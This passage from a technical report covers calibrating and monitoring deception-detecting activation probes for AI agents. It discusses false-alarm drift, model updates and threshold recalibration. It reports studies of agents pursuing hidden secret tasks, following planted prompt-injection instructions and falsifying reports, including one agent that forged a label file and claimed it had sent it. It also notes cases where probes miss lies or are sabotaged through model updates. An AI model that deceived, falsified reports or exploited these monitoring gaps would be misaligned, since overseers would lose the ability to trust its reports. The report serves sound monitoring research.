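The measured rates are between about half and three quarters of what independence predicts. Nearly all of Haiku's false alarms concerned firewall changes, which only some tasks require, so the alarms clustered somewhat. The measured rates were still far above the lower limit. An error rate of about one in 800 per check was enough to flag a quarter of Qwen's honest runs.

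Keeping the task-level false-alarm rate low also lowers recall. If steps are independent and the operator wants only 1% of honest fifty-step tasks to raise an alarm, each step can have an FPR of only 0.02%. In the worked example, this moves the threshold from 2.326 to 3.54 and lowers recall on a single deceptive step from 75% to 29%. But repetition can also help the operator. If an agent lies at five steps, and those steps are independent too, the probe catches at least one of the lies more than 80% of the time at the higher threshold.

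Longer tasks cause drift by themselves, just as longer texts do for a probe that takes the maximum over tokens. If 5% of honest ten-step tasks raise an alarm and steps are independent, about 19% of honest forty-step tasks will (1 − 0.95⁴). An operator who gives an agent longer assignments will see more interrupted tasks even if the distribution of scores at each step hasn't changed.

### Calibrating on whole tasks

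An operator can set the threshold from the highest score in each benign task. This requires no assumption about how the steps within a task are related, but the tasks must be independent of each other, and future tasks must resemble them in length and content.

Xueping Gao did this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (October 2026), using the Neyman–Pearson rule at 95% confidence. Gao fixed every threshold before seeing its results on the test cases. The study covers four settings, and none of its probes was built to detect deception. In the first setting, the probe predicts whether a request has high stakes, and in the second, whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. Both probes score single requests, so repeated chances for a false alarm hardly arise.

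The other two settings use an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. In AgentDojo, a test environment for tool-using agents, a tool returns text containing a planted instruction, and the probe predicts whether the agent will follow it. The probe reads the activations after the agent receives that text and before it acts. In ST-WebAgentBench, the agent works in a browser on customer-management software, and before each action the probe predicts whether the task will fail.

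For AgentDojo, Gao had the agent attempt each case ten times, with some randomness in its choices. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scores above the threshold, and as a detection if any of its unsafe attempts does. The test had 75 cases with at least one safe attempt and 38 with at least one unsafe attempt. The 31 cases with both are included in both rates.

The table shows results for the probes that read only activations. "Last token" and "mean" are two ways of reading the same AgentDojo prompt.

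| What the probe predicts | Benign calibration cases | AUROC | FPR and recall at the 5% setting | FPR and recall at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| Planted instruction, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Planted instruction, mean | 100 | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
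| Browser task failure | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

On AgentDojo, the last-token probe's 18.7% FPR at the 10% setting comes from the 14 false alarms among 75 benign cases mentioned earlier. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of so many false alarms would have been about 0.002. This assumes the cases are independent, but cases built on the same user task may resemble one another, so the true probability could be higher.

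The excess probably came from the test cases rather than from anything specific to activations. Gao also built one monitor that used only the visible text and another that combined the text with the activations. Each raised false alarms on 15 of the 75 cases, or 20%.

The mean probe had the highest AUROC on AgentDojo, 0.922, but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks single attempts, while recall counts whole cases. Each benign case also had up to ten chances to produce an extreme score, which tends to push up a threshold set on the highest scores. At the 10% setting, the probe raised no false alarms and caught four of the 38 positive cases. Its threshold may therefore have been too high, although a correctly set threshold would also produce no false alarms about 6% of the time. The other probe's threshold was too low on the same cases.

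Gao also trained the refusal probe to do well specifically at FPRs up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. An operator who chose between the two probes by AUROC would have picked the worse alarm. However, Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

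ST-WebAgentBench had 23 benign calibration cases, too few for any threshold. The shortage is easy to overlook because there were many more steps than cases. The test part alone had 2,237 scored steps, but they came from only 173 runs, many of them variants of the same tasks.

### How much the ten attempts matter

The rates that Gao measured with ten attempts per case do not apply to an agent that tries each task once, or to a system that stops at the first alarm and so never makes the later attempts. Gao therefore recalculated the results with one, three and five attempts per case, setting a new threshold each time. At the 10% setting, the text-only and combined monitors had FPRs between 9% and 13% with these fewer attempts, compared with 20% with ten.

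The large excess appeared only in the ten-attempt version, which weakens the evidence for drift. However, the smaller versions had just 34 to 66 benign cases, so a moderate excess could easily have gone undetected. With single attempts, the combined monitor's recall ranged from 0% to 96% depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used, so an operator can't predict recall from these results.

There were also only 38 positive cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 before running the test, so the study labels its AgentDojo result as having insufficient support. The shortfall hardly affects the mean probe's result, because a probe that catches none of 38 independent cases is unlikely to have a true recall above about 9%. But all the AgentDojo results come from one small model, one kind of attack and four groups of tasks.

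The FPR also differed between groups of tasks. At the 5% setting, both of the text-only monitor's false alarms were in tasks involving Slack, a workplace chat program. Its FPR there was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall. Two false alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but an acceptable average FPR can still mean repeated interruptions for one group of users.

### A probe for false reports

*AgentDecept* (October 2026) tests probes on deception itself. Its agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps while under pressure from things such as a failing tool or a message from a manager. In one case, a user asked an agent to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label.

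A language model labeled each agent's reports as misleading or not by comparing them with the record of what the agent had seen and done. The labels don't show whether the agent intended to mislead. The researchers ran the finished transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations rather than those of the agents that wrote the reports. The probe therefore had no access to information the agents had but did not write down.

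The test had 37 runs with a falsified report and 295 without. The falsification probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 19% of the falsified runs at a 1% FPR and 57% at 2%. With so few falsified runs, the true detection rate at a 2% FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 73%.

Those FPRs are per neutral turn, so if turns were independent, a 2% rate would flag 28% of honest runs of the average length, 16 turns. The AUROC suggests that the true figure was much lower. If it compares whole runs, as the counts suggest, the honest run scored higher in only 2.1% of pairs of one honest and one falsified run. At the 2% setting, 43% of falsified runs scored below the threshold, so each honest run above the threshold outscored at least that 43%. At most about 5% of honest runs (2.1% divided by 43%) can therefore have scored above the threshold.

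This is better than the formula for independent steps predicts. Either the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold scored higher than the turns in these honest runs. The same argument gives no limit at the 5% setting, where the probe caught all 37 falsified runs. If turns were independent at that setting, 56% of honest runs would raise an alarm.

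### Probes compared with text monitors

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents secret tasks in their system prompts. Each agent did 700 runs in SHADE-Arena's 14 scenarios and 3,140 in BashArena, which covers computer administration and programming; these totals include honest runs. Unlike the probe in *AgentDecept*, the probes in *Telling FIBS* read the agent's own activations, at the question that follows each step.

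The researchers compared the probes with language models that read the agent's actions and rated each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. At a 1% false positive rate per step, the best probe on each agent flagged more steps than either the agent monitoring itself or Kimi K3, a large open model. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe led Kimi K3 by 25 to 28 percentage points. Among the other monitors they tried, only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the best probe, and only on Kimi K3's own SHADE-Arena runs, where it flagged 65.1% of the steps after the secret task began and the probe flagged 64.5%.

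The table compares a probe and two text monitors on the same sample of BashArena steps, again at a 1% FPR per step.

| Agent | Probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Agent monitoring itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | no alarms |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

On Qwen, the probe caught twice as many steps as Haiku did, though their AUROCs were almost the same, 0.980 and 0.976. Part of the probe's advantage comes from its finer scores. The text monitors give whole-number scores, and ties between steps limit where a threshold can be set. Nemotron gave the maximum score of 100 to 1.03% of its benign steps, so no threshold could flag any steps and still keep the FPR within 1%. Companies' safety filters also blocked some requests to the commercial monitors, and the researchers counted each block as the highest possible suspicion. A text monitor with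 finer scores and no blocked requests might come closer to the probes.

The thresholds are less realistic than the comparison. The researchers set them on the same steps they used for testing, which guarantees the 1% FPR. The benign steps also included early steps from agents that had received the secret task but not yet started on it. These early steps made up about a third of Qwen's benign steps in SHADE-Arena and over half in BashArena. Ordinary honest agents have no secret task in their instructions. If having one already raises the score, these thresholds are too high for ordinary traffic, and a threshold set only on honest agents would catch more.

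A false-alarm rate of 1% per step can still be too high for an operator. Qwen's honest runs averaged about 31 steps in SHADE-Arena and 78 in BashArena. If steps were independent, 27% and 54% of those runs would raise at least one false alarm. Detection would also be better per run than per step, because a typical Qwen run in SHADE-Arena had about 14 steps after the secret task began, each giving the probe another chance to detect it. The researchers warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

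### Taking a threshold to a new environment

| Study | What the probe detects | Benign examples behind the threshold | Unit for false alarms | Where the threshold was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, AgentDojo | Obeying a planted instruction | 100 cases of up to ten attempts | Case | Other user tasks in AgentDojo |
| *AgentDecept* | False reports | Neutral turns | Turn | The same simulated apps |
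| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Hidden second tasks | Honest steps and steps before the second task began | Step | The same steps |
| *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* | Help with hacking | 3,846 conversations | Conversation | New conversations, including another data set |

Neither of the two deception studies applied a threshold from one agent environment to another. Hollinsworth and colleagues would have had to check the scale of their SHADE-Arena threshold before reusing it in BashArena, because they asked the agents a different question there. Their probes ranked agents' steps well despite being trained mostly on ordinary conversations, which shows that ranking can carry over.

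The best evidence on thresholds comes from the cyber-misuse probe (November 2026), which reads Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of benign validation conversations, counting a conversation as flagged if any of its chunks raised an alarm. On new conversations from the same mixture of sources, the probe flagged 5.4% of the benign ones and 94% of the harmful ones. Calibrating on whole conversations therefore kept the false-alarm rate close to the 5% limit when the traffic was similar.

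At the same thresholds, the FPR varied widely between sources: 2.5% for conversations generated by the researchers' own automated attack system, 6.9% for deployment data, and 9.6% and 19.3% for data from two outside suppliers. The last figure has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points. In a separate set of 3,217 benign coding sessions, some about a million tokens long, the probe flagged only 0.56%. Long sessions offer many chances for a false alarm, but ordinary coding evidently looked much less like hacking than the benign conversations used to set the threshold.

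The cyber-misuse study also tested whether probes transfer between simulated and real tools. In a simulated environment, a language model generates the result of each command the agent issues. In an executable one, the commands run inside an isolated container. The researchers trained one probe on each kind of run and tested both on executable runs. They measured ranking only over FPRs up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on simulated runs scored 0.012 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.025 lower to 0.001 higher. When the probes were tested on simulated runs instead, the difference was less than 0.001.

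This result is encouraging for training deception probes on simulated agents, which are cheaper to produce, but it concerns ranking, not the FPR at a fixed threshold. Leaving out real users' data hurt performance much more than simulating the tools did. A probe trained only on conversations from the automated attack system scored 0.698 on deployment and supplier data, compared with 0.836 for a probe trained on a mixture of all the sources. Real data is also needed to set the thresholds. Thresholds that flagged 2.5% of the attack system's benign conversations flagged nearly three times that share of benign deployment conversations, so an operator who calibrated only on generated runs would have started with too many false alarms.

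## Noticing drift without labels

An operator rarely has labels for this week's conversations, but can still look at how the probe scores them and run stored text through any version of the model.

### Replaying stored text after an update

After a model update, the operator can run the calibration set through the new version and count the benign cases that score above the old threshold. With 1,000 benign cases and a nominal FPR of 1%, about ten scored above it before the update. If 30 do now, the FPR has roughly tripled. This needs no new labels, because the operator already knows the stored cases are benign.

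Replay can catch failures that barely affect AUROC. Shire and Kim kept their harmful-prompt probes and 1% thresholds fixed while replacing the model with a later public release. When the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC fell by only 0.0058. With the next release of the chat model, the FPR instead fell by about 95% and recall dropped from 74% to 37%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

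They then compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, data set and layer. They called a combination damaged if its FPR had at least doubled or fallen by at least half, and about 103 met that definition.

| Check on the updated model | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Count stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimate the FPR from the mean and spread of benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
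| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Look for a large fall in AUROC, or a low one | 1.9% | 100% |

The estimate fits one bell curve to the old benign scores and another to the new ones, then compares the shares above the threshold T:

estimated change in FPR = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones. In the report's worked example, if the benign mean rises from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, the estimated FPR rises from 1% to 3.3%. This method uses all 1,000 scores, while the count depends on the few near the threshold. However, this method assumes that the highest scores follow a bell curve. The two methods did about equally well, so the simpler count is a reasonable default.

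The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, wherever it occurs, so it also detects shifts in the middle of the distribution that don't change the number of alarms. This is probably why it flagged almost half of the harmless updates.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the threshold still works. The bell-curve estimate did not flag about 56 combinations, but about 15% of those were damaged.

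### Stored replies or fresh ones

Deception probes usually score a model's replies, so an operator comparing two versions of a model must decide which replies to use. Running both versions on the same stored replies isolates the change in activations. Having each version write its own replies also captures changes in wording, length and tone.

Testing the new model on both the old model's stored replies and its own new replies separates the effect of changed activations from the effect of changed replies. Suppose the false positive rate (FPR) is 1% when the old model reads its stored replies, 1.6% when the new model reads those same replies, and 3% when the new model reads its own. The changed activations then account for 0.6 percentage points of the rise and the changed replies for 1.4. The 3% is a true FPR only if the new replies are honest, and nobody has checked them. Prompts that give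 the model no reason to lie make dishonest replies less likely.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that compares fresh replies from two versions of a model. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates every reply. A small neural network is trained on earlier batches to learn how the two sets of scores differ, and the tester uses it to bet on the next batch. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and declares a change if the capital reaches 20. If the two versions behave alike, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

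Their main experiment used toxicity scores. They fine-tuned three chat models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. On Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 replies, and larger changes took fewer replies to detect. An operator could use deception-probe scores instead and set a tolerance so that small differences don't count.

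Replay can also reveal unannounced updates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes from hourly queries to 189 commercial endpoints over more than four months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. The method compares output probabilities rather than activations, but a suspected change would give an operator reason to replay the calibration set.

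### Counting alarms

Replaying old text can't reveal a change in traffic, because an unchanged model gives that text the same scores as before. The operator has to monitor live conversations instead, and the simplest way is to count alarms.

With 10,000 conversations a day and a 1% false positive rate, a probe raises about 100 false alarms a day on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the rate rises to 1.5%, the average becomes 150, five standard deviations above normal. A rule that warns at 130 alarms would catch this increase on the first day about 95% of the time.

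Smaller services with stricter thresholds have to wait much longer. At 1,000 conversations a day and a 0.1% FPR, the operator expects one false alarm a day. If the rate rises to 0.15%, the expected excess after n days is 0.5n, while the standard deviation is about √n. The excess reaches three standard deviations after 36 days, or about five weeks. Even then the chance of having crossed the line is only about one half, and it takes about 100 days to reach 95%. In general, if the alarm rate p rises by a factor g, the expected excess reaches k standard deviations after about

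conversations needed = k² / (p · (g − 1)²)

For a rise of one half and three standard deviations, this is 3,600 conversations at a 1% rate and 36,000 at 0.1%.

Real counts vary more than this, because one user may send many similar requests. If alarms come in groups of five, the standard deviation at the larger service is 22 instead of 10, and a count of 150 is only 2.2 standard deviations above normal. The operator should also compare the count with the number expected from the FPR measured at launch, not from the nominal 1%.

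Checking every day creates false warnings too. Under a bell curve, a count exceeds its mean by three standard deviations about 0.13% of the time, so a year of daily checks has a 39% chance of at least one false warning. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran common drift tests on 30 daily batches of census data that had not changed. The population stability index, which sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each, raised a warning on all 30 days with batches of 50 and on 29 with batches of 100. With batches of 200, it warned on fewer than two days. In a batch of 50, each bin holds only about five cases, so chance differences look large.

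### Watching the whole score distribution

Counting alarms discards most of the information in the scores. In the worked example with a 0.1% FPR, an upward shift of 0.12 standard deviations raises the FPR to 0.15%. For the smaller service, tracking the average score detects this shift at three standard errors after about 600 conversations, which takes less than a day, while counting alarms takes five weeks.

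This advantage disappears if only a few conversations change. Suppose a new game brings in honest role-play that makes up 0.05% of traffic, and all of it scores above the threshold. The alarm rate again rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, but the average score hardly moves. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, a study of phishing detectors, give a bound that shows how much a small change can matter:

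FPR ≤ α + ε

Here α is the nominal FPR, and ε is the total variation distance between the calibration set and new benign traffic. This distance is roughly the share of cases that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, so a change in 2% of benign traffic could raise a 1% FPR to 3%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 9,000 conversations in each of two samples for a gap of 0.02 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

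Large shifts can also be harmless. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested a monitor that looked for drift in the activations of models for radio signals. It warned in 58% of periods when the model's error had risen substantially and in 34% of periods when it had not. A monitor that tracked the error warned in 82% and 9% of those periods, respectively. Averaging over five periods improved the error monitor but raised the activation monitor's false warnings to 60%, because the additional data made it more sensitive to harmless changes.

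### What a changed alarm rate means

The alarm rate mixes correct and false alarms. If a fraction π of conversations is deceptive, then

alarm rate = π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR

Suppose 10 of the larger service's 10,000 daily conversations are deceptive and the probe's recall is 75%. The probe then raises about 107 alarms a day. Fifty more alarms a day could mean that the FPR has risen to 1.5%, or that nearly 70 more conversations a day are deceptive. An operator who assumes drift and raises the threshold could hide a real increase in deception.

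A steady alarm rate can be just as misleading, because a fall in recall removes few alarms. At this service, if recall fell from 75% to 37% and nothing else changed, the drop in alarms would take more than two months to reach three standard deviations.

Detectors of AI-written scientific abstracts show how far recall can fall at a fixed nominal FPR. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), detectors trained only on older language models, with thresholds set for a 5% FPR, caught 58% of abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 14% of those rewritten by a model called Muse-Glimmer. Human-written abstracts don't change when newer models are adopted, so the false-alarm rate on them would not reveal the drop in recall.

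### Labelled audits and known lies

A reviewer can often tell why the alarm rate rose by reading a small sample of alarms. In the example above, about 7% of alarms are normally correct. If the 50 extra alarms are all false, that share falls to about 5%, and if they are all correct, it rises to about 37%. In a sample of 50 alarms, the reviewer would find two or three deceptive conversations in the first case and about 18 in the second.

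Measuring recall this way takes far more work, because reviewers must also find the lies that raised no alarm. Estimating a recall of 75% to within ten percentage points requires about 72 confirmed lies. If one conversation in a thousand is deceptive, a random audit would have to cover about 72,000 conversations, and reviewers would still disagree about some of them.

Replaying known lies takes less work. With 100 independent test cases, the standard error on a recall of 75% is about four percentage points, so the operator would notice a fall to 50%. Hollinsworth and colleagues make such cases by asking a model exam questions to find out what it believes, then pressuring it to give a different answer. An operator could repeat this after every model update so that the labels reflect the new model's beliefs.

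Known positives also help detect sabotage. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and wants the probe to miss one category of harmful prompt. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attacks cut recall without triggering the AUROC check or the bell-curve estimate. A test on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught all three. Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it. It also covers only the categories the operator thought to include, which is a serious limit for deception.

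### Tests that run continuously

An operator who wants to check after every conversation needs a test that allows for repeated looks. Conformal test martingales do this by betting, as Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) explain in *Retrain or not retrain*. Each new probe score gets a rank p between 0 and 1, the share of scores so far that lie below it. If the order of the conversations carries no information, these ranks are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tester who suspects that scores are rising can multiply the capital after each conversation by

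1 + (p − 0.5)

A rank of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a rank of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6, so on average the tester gains nothing unless high ranks become more common. If the capital starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 100 without a real change is at most 1%, however often the tester looks. Vovk and colleagues use a mixture of bets on high ranks, bets on low ranks and no bet, which covers shifts in both directions.

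They tested the method on a stream of white wines that switched to red. Ranking each wine by its distance from the training data, which requires no labels, detected the switch after a median of 29 red wines. Ranking by the signed error in predicted quality, which requires the true quality, took 55 to 156. The label-free version was faster because it reacts to any change in the wines, even if the predictions haven't become worse.

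During a long period without drift, the capital shrinks and the test becomes slow to react. A variant called CUSUM divides the current capital by its lowest earlier value. If it warns when that ratio reaches one million, the average wait for a false warning is at least a million observations, or 100 days at 10,000 conversations a day.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports several weaknesses in these martingales. A change that is present from the first observation goes unnoticed, because the test compares the stream only with itself. Starting the stream with the calibration set should help, though in the paper's simulations most runs still missed a harmful change that came after 100 normal observations. Slow harmful drift looked much like slow harmless drift, and after a while the test can treat the new distribution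 as normal.

Their alternative tracks the error rate directly. It computes an upper confidence limit U for the original error rate and, after every new case, a lower limit L for the current one. It warns when

L > U + tolerance

The lower limit holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check continuously and still bound the chance of ever getting a false warning. The method needs true labels for at least some live cases, although they may arrive late. The simulations used a tolerance of five percentage points, so a rise in FPR from 1% to 6% would not trigger a warning. The method also allows a relative tolerance, which suits a low FPR better.

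*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces live labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still picked out many of the worst cases. The method's guarantee assumes that the predictor doesn't start mistaking more low-error cases for high-error ones, and a new kind of traffic could break that assumption. Training the predictor for a deception probe would also require labelled examples of the probe's mistakes, including lies it missed.

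| Method | Labels on new data | What a warning means |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal test martingale on probe scores | None | New scores differ from earlier ones |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Some, possibly late | The error rate has risen beyond the tolerance |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None, but labels needed beforehand | Predicted errors have become more common |
| Richter and colleagues | None | Two versions' replies score differently |

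### Predicting which probes will go stale

An operator with many probes may want to know which to check first. Duan trained models to predict how much AUROC each probe in the benchmark would lose, using only information available before testing the updated model. The inputs included the type of update, the monitor, the layer, and the probe's original AUROC, calibration error and recall at a low FPR. They also included the size of the probe's weights and the distance between the average activations of the two classes.

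Duan compared these predictors with lookup tables that gave the average loss for similar cases. Each test left out one group during training, and Duan required an improvement of at least 0.05 in rank correlation.

| Group left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |
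| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |

The predictor missed the required margin on an unseen model, which is the situation an operator faces when first monitoring a new model. The benchmark had only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and predict the other. Most of its accuracy also came from four simple inputs, the model, monitor, update and layer. In Duan's comparison of inputs, those four alone gave a rank correlation of 0.669, and adding the rest raised it to 0.703.

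Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to test first, not to declare a probe safe. It predicts losses in AUROC, so it could assign a low risk to an update that shifts every score and multiplies the false alarms. None of its training examples came from deception probes. Replaying 1,000 benign cases takes little enough compute to do for every probe after every update, so the predictor would be more useful for deciding which probes to test first on known lies, which take a lot of work to make and check.

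## Recalibrating the threshold and repairing the probe

Setting a new threshold is the easiest repair, because the operator only has to score some honest text and pick a number. This corrects a constant shift in the probe's scores, but it doesn't restore a lost ability to rank deceptive text above honest text.

| What changed | What the operator sees | Repair | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
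| All scores moved together | More or fewer alarms on stored honest text, but known lies still rank above it | New threshold | Honest text scored on the new model |
| The model's activations turned away from the probe's weights | Stored lies rank worse on the new model | Realignment or retraining, then a new threshold | The same text run through both models, or the old training set |
| Honest traffic came to resemble deception | More false alarms on live traffic, but not on stored text | Retraining with the new kind of honest text, then a new threshold | Confirmed honest examples of that kind |
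| The model lies in a new way | New lies score low, old ones do not | Retraining with the new lies, then a new threshold | Confirmed lies of that kind |
| The operator counts alarms per task instead of per reply | Too many honest tasks raise an alarm | New threshold | Whole honest tasks |

Recalibrating the threshold comes last because every other repair changes the scores. Bista and colleagues advise freezing the scorer after any such change, then collecting and scoring a fresh benign set before turning the alarm back on.

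### Choosing a new threshold

The calibration cases should be replies by the updated model to the requests it will receive. Before a release there are no such replies, but an operator can generate them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes taking past conversations with GPT-5.5 and having the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite only the final reply. OpenAI uses the results to forecast how often the new model will produce disallowed content, not to set thresholds. When it tried the method on GPT-5.5, the forecast rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. An operator could use the same replies to calibrate a probe, although the earlier replies in each conversation would still come from the old model.

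After release, the easiest honest text to collect is traffic that raised no alarm, but using only that text causes a steady error. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed benign cases are not a random sample, because some were cleared automatically and others by an analyst or a customer. Suppose an operator recalibrates every month on conversations that scored below the current threshold. The first threshold had a 1% FPR, so the new set lacks the top 1% of honest scores. The top 1% of what remains starts lower, and the new threshold flags 1.99% of honest traffic. After k rounds,

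FPR = 1 − 0.99ᵏ⁺¹

which reaches 12% after a year. To avoid this, the operator has to put the false alarms back into the set in the proportion in which they occurred.

After collecting and checking the cases, the operator scores them with the same layer, tokens and aggregation rule as the live alarm, then picks the threshold by rank. For a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, or the fifth-highest for 95% confidence of meeting the target.

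The operator then tests the threshold on a second set of honest cases. If the test fails and the operator adjusts the threshold until those cases pass, the cases become calibration data, and the operator needs a third set to test the new threshold.

Recalibrating too often can add more error than it removes. A threshold set on 1,000 cases can, by chance, be as far off target as an upward offset of 0.2 would put it in the worked example. If an operator already has a threshold based on 10,000 cases, keeping it through a drift of that size may be better than replacing it with one based on this week's 1,000.

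The operator should also measure recall on known lies at the new threshold, since meethe FPR target doesn't guarantee good recall. Bista and colleagues had GPT-4o rate emails as phishing or legitimate and set a threshold for a 1% FPR on 2,000 legitimate emails. The measured FPR was 0.1%, but recall was only 56%. A threshold tuned in the usual way, on a validation set, gave 89% recall at an FPR of 1.5%. GPT-4o had used only ten different scores, so no threshold was available between these two. Averaging three ratings per email gave finer scores and raised recall to 73% at an FPR of 0.5%. This problem mainly affects language models that serve as a second check behind a probe.

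### Lies in the benign set

Recalibrating a deception probe on live traffic assumes that the traffic is honest, but nobody knows whether it is. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception, but also that its model Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false. Such replies could easily end up in the "ordinary" conversations used for recalibration.

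Let c be the share of the calibration set that is secretly deceptive and α the nominal FPR. The operator places the threshold so that a fraction α of the whole set scores above it, which means that

(1 − c) · FPR + c · recall = α

where recall refers to the kinds of lie in the set. Suppose the lies outscore all the honest cases and α is 1%. If 0.5% of the set is deceptive, the lies fill half of the places above the threshold. The alarm still catches them all, and the FPR is about 0.5% instead of 1%. The operator loses some recall on weaker lies but has fewer false alarms.

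If 2% of the set is deceptive, the lies fill every place above the threshold and half of them are left below it. The FPR is zero, and the alarm misses half of the lies. A better probe would not help. Since the FPR can't be negative, the equation gives

recall ≤ α / c

so at least half of the lies pass, whatever the scores look like. The more common a lie is in the calibration set, the smaller the share of such lies that the alarm can catch.

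In the worked example, lies overlap with honest replies, and the damage is more gradual.

| Deceptive share of the calibration set | Threshold | True FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 2.48 | 0.66% | 70% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.38% | 63% |
| 2% | 3.11 | 0.09% | 45% |

An operator who watches only false alarms would take the last row for a success.

Deceptive replies are especially likely to distort the threshold when the calibration set is small. A 1% limit requires at least 299 cases, and with exactly 299 the threshold is the highest score in the set. If one reply in 200 is deceptive, the set has a 78% chance of containing at least one lie, and a single high-scoring lie is enough to set the threshold.

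Reviewers don't have to read the whole set to fix this. A lie that scores like ordinary honest text hardly moves the threshold, so they can start with the highest score and work down, discarding lies, until they have found ten honest cases. The tenth honest score becomes the threshold. If the 20 highest-scoring transcripts in a set of 1,000 are lies, reviewers read 30 transcripts. Wrongly discarding honest cases lowers the threshold instead of raising it. If reviewers discard five, the threshold falls to about the fifteenth-highest honest score and the FPR rises to 1.5%.

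Another option is to calibrate on prompts that give the model no reason to lie. This set is less likely to contain lies, but it differs from real traffic. An operator could set one threshold on each kind of text and read the live conversations that score between the two. If these are honest fiction and role-play, the higher threshold is better. If many are lies, the live set was contaminated.

### Thresholds for changing traffic

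Picking a threshold by rank is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into guarantees about error rates. For a new case with score s and m calibration cases, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (m + 1)

and the alarm goes off when p ≤ α. With 1,000 cases and a 1% target, this happens when at most nine calibration scores are as high as s, so the threshold is again the tenth-highest score. The average FPR is at most 1% if the calibration cases and new honest cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

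If new honest traffic differs from the calibration set, the FPR is still bounded by α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the two, but this bound is often very loose. In the worked example, an upward offset of 0.5 gives an ε of about 20%, so the bound allows an FPR of up to 21%, while the actual FPR is 3.4%. Bista and colleagues note that monitoring can warn of a shift but doesn't restore the original guarantee.

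Weighted conformal prediction can restore it for one kind of change. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight equal to how common such a case is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the old. The weighted p-value is

p = (w + sum of wᵢ over calibration cases with sᵢ ≥ s) / (w + sum of all wᵢ)

where w is the new case's own weight. If 5% of the calibration set is role-play and 20% of live honest traffic is, each role-play case gets a weight of 4 and every other case a weight of 0.84.

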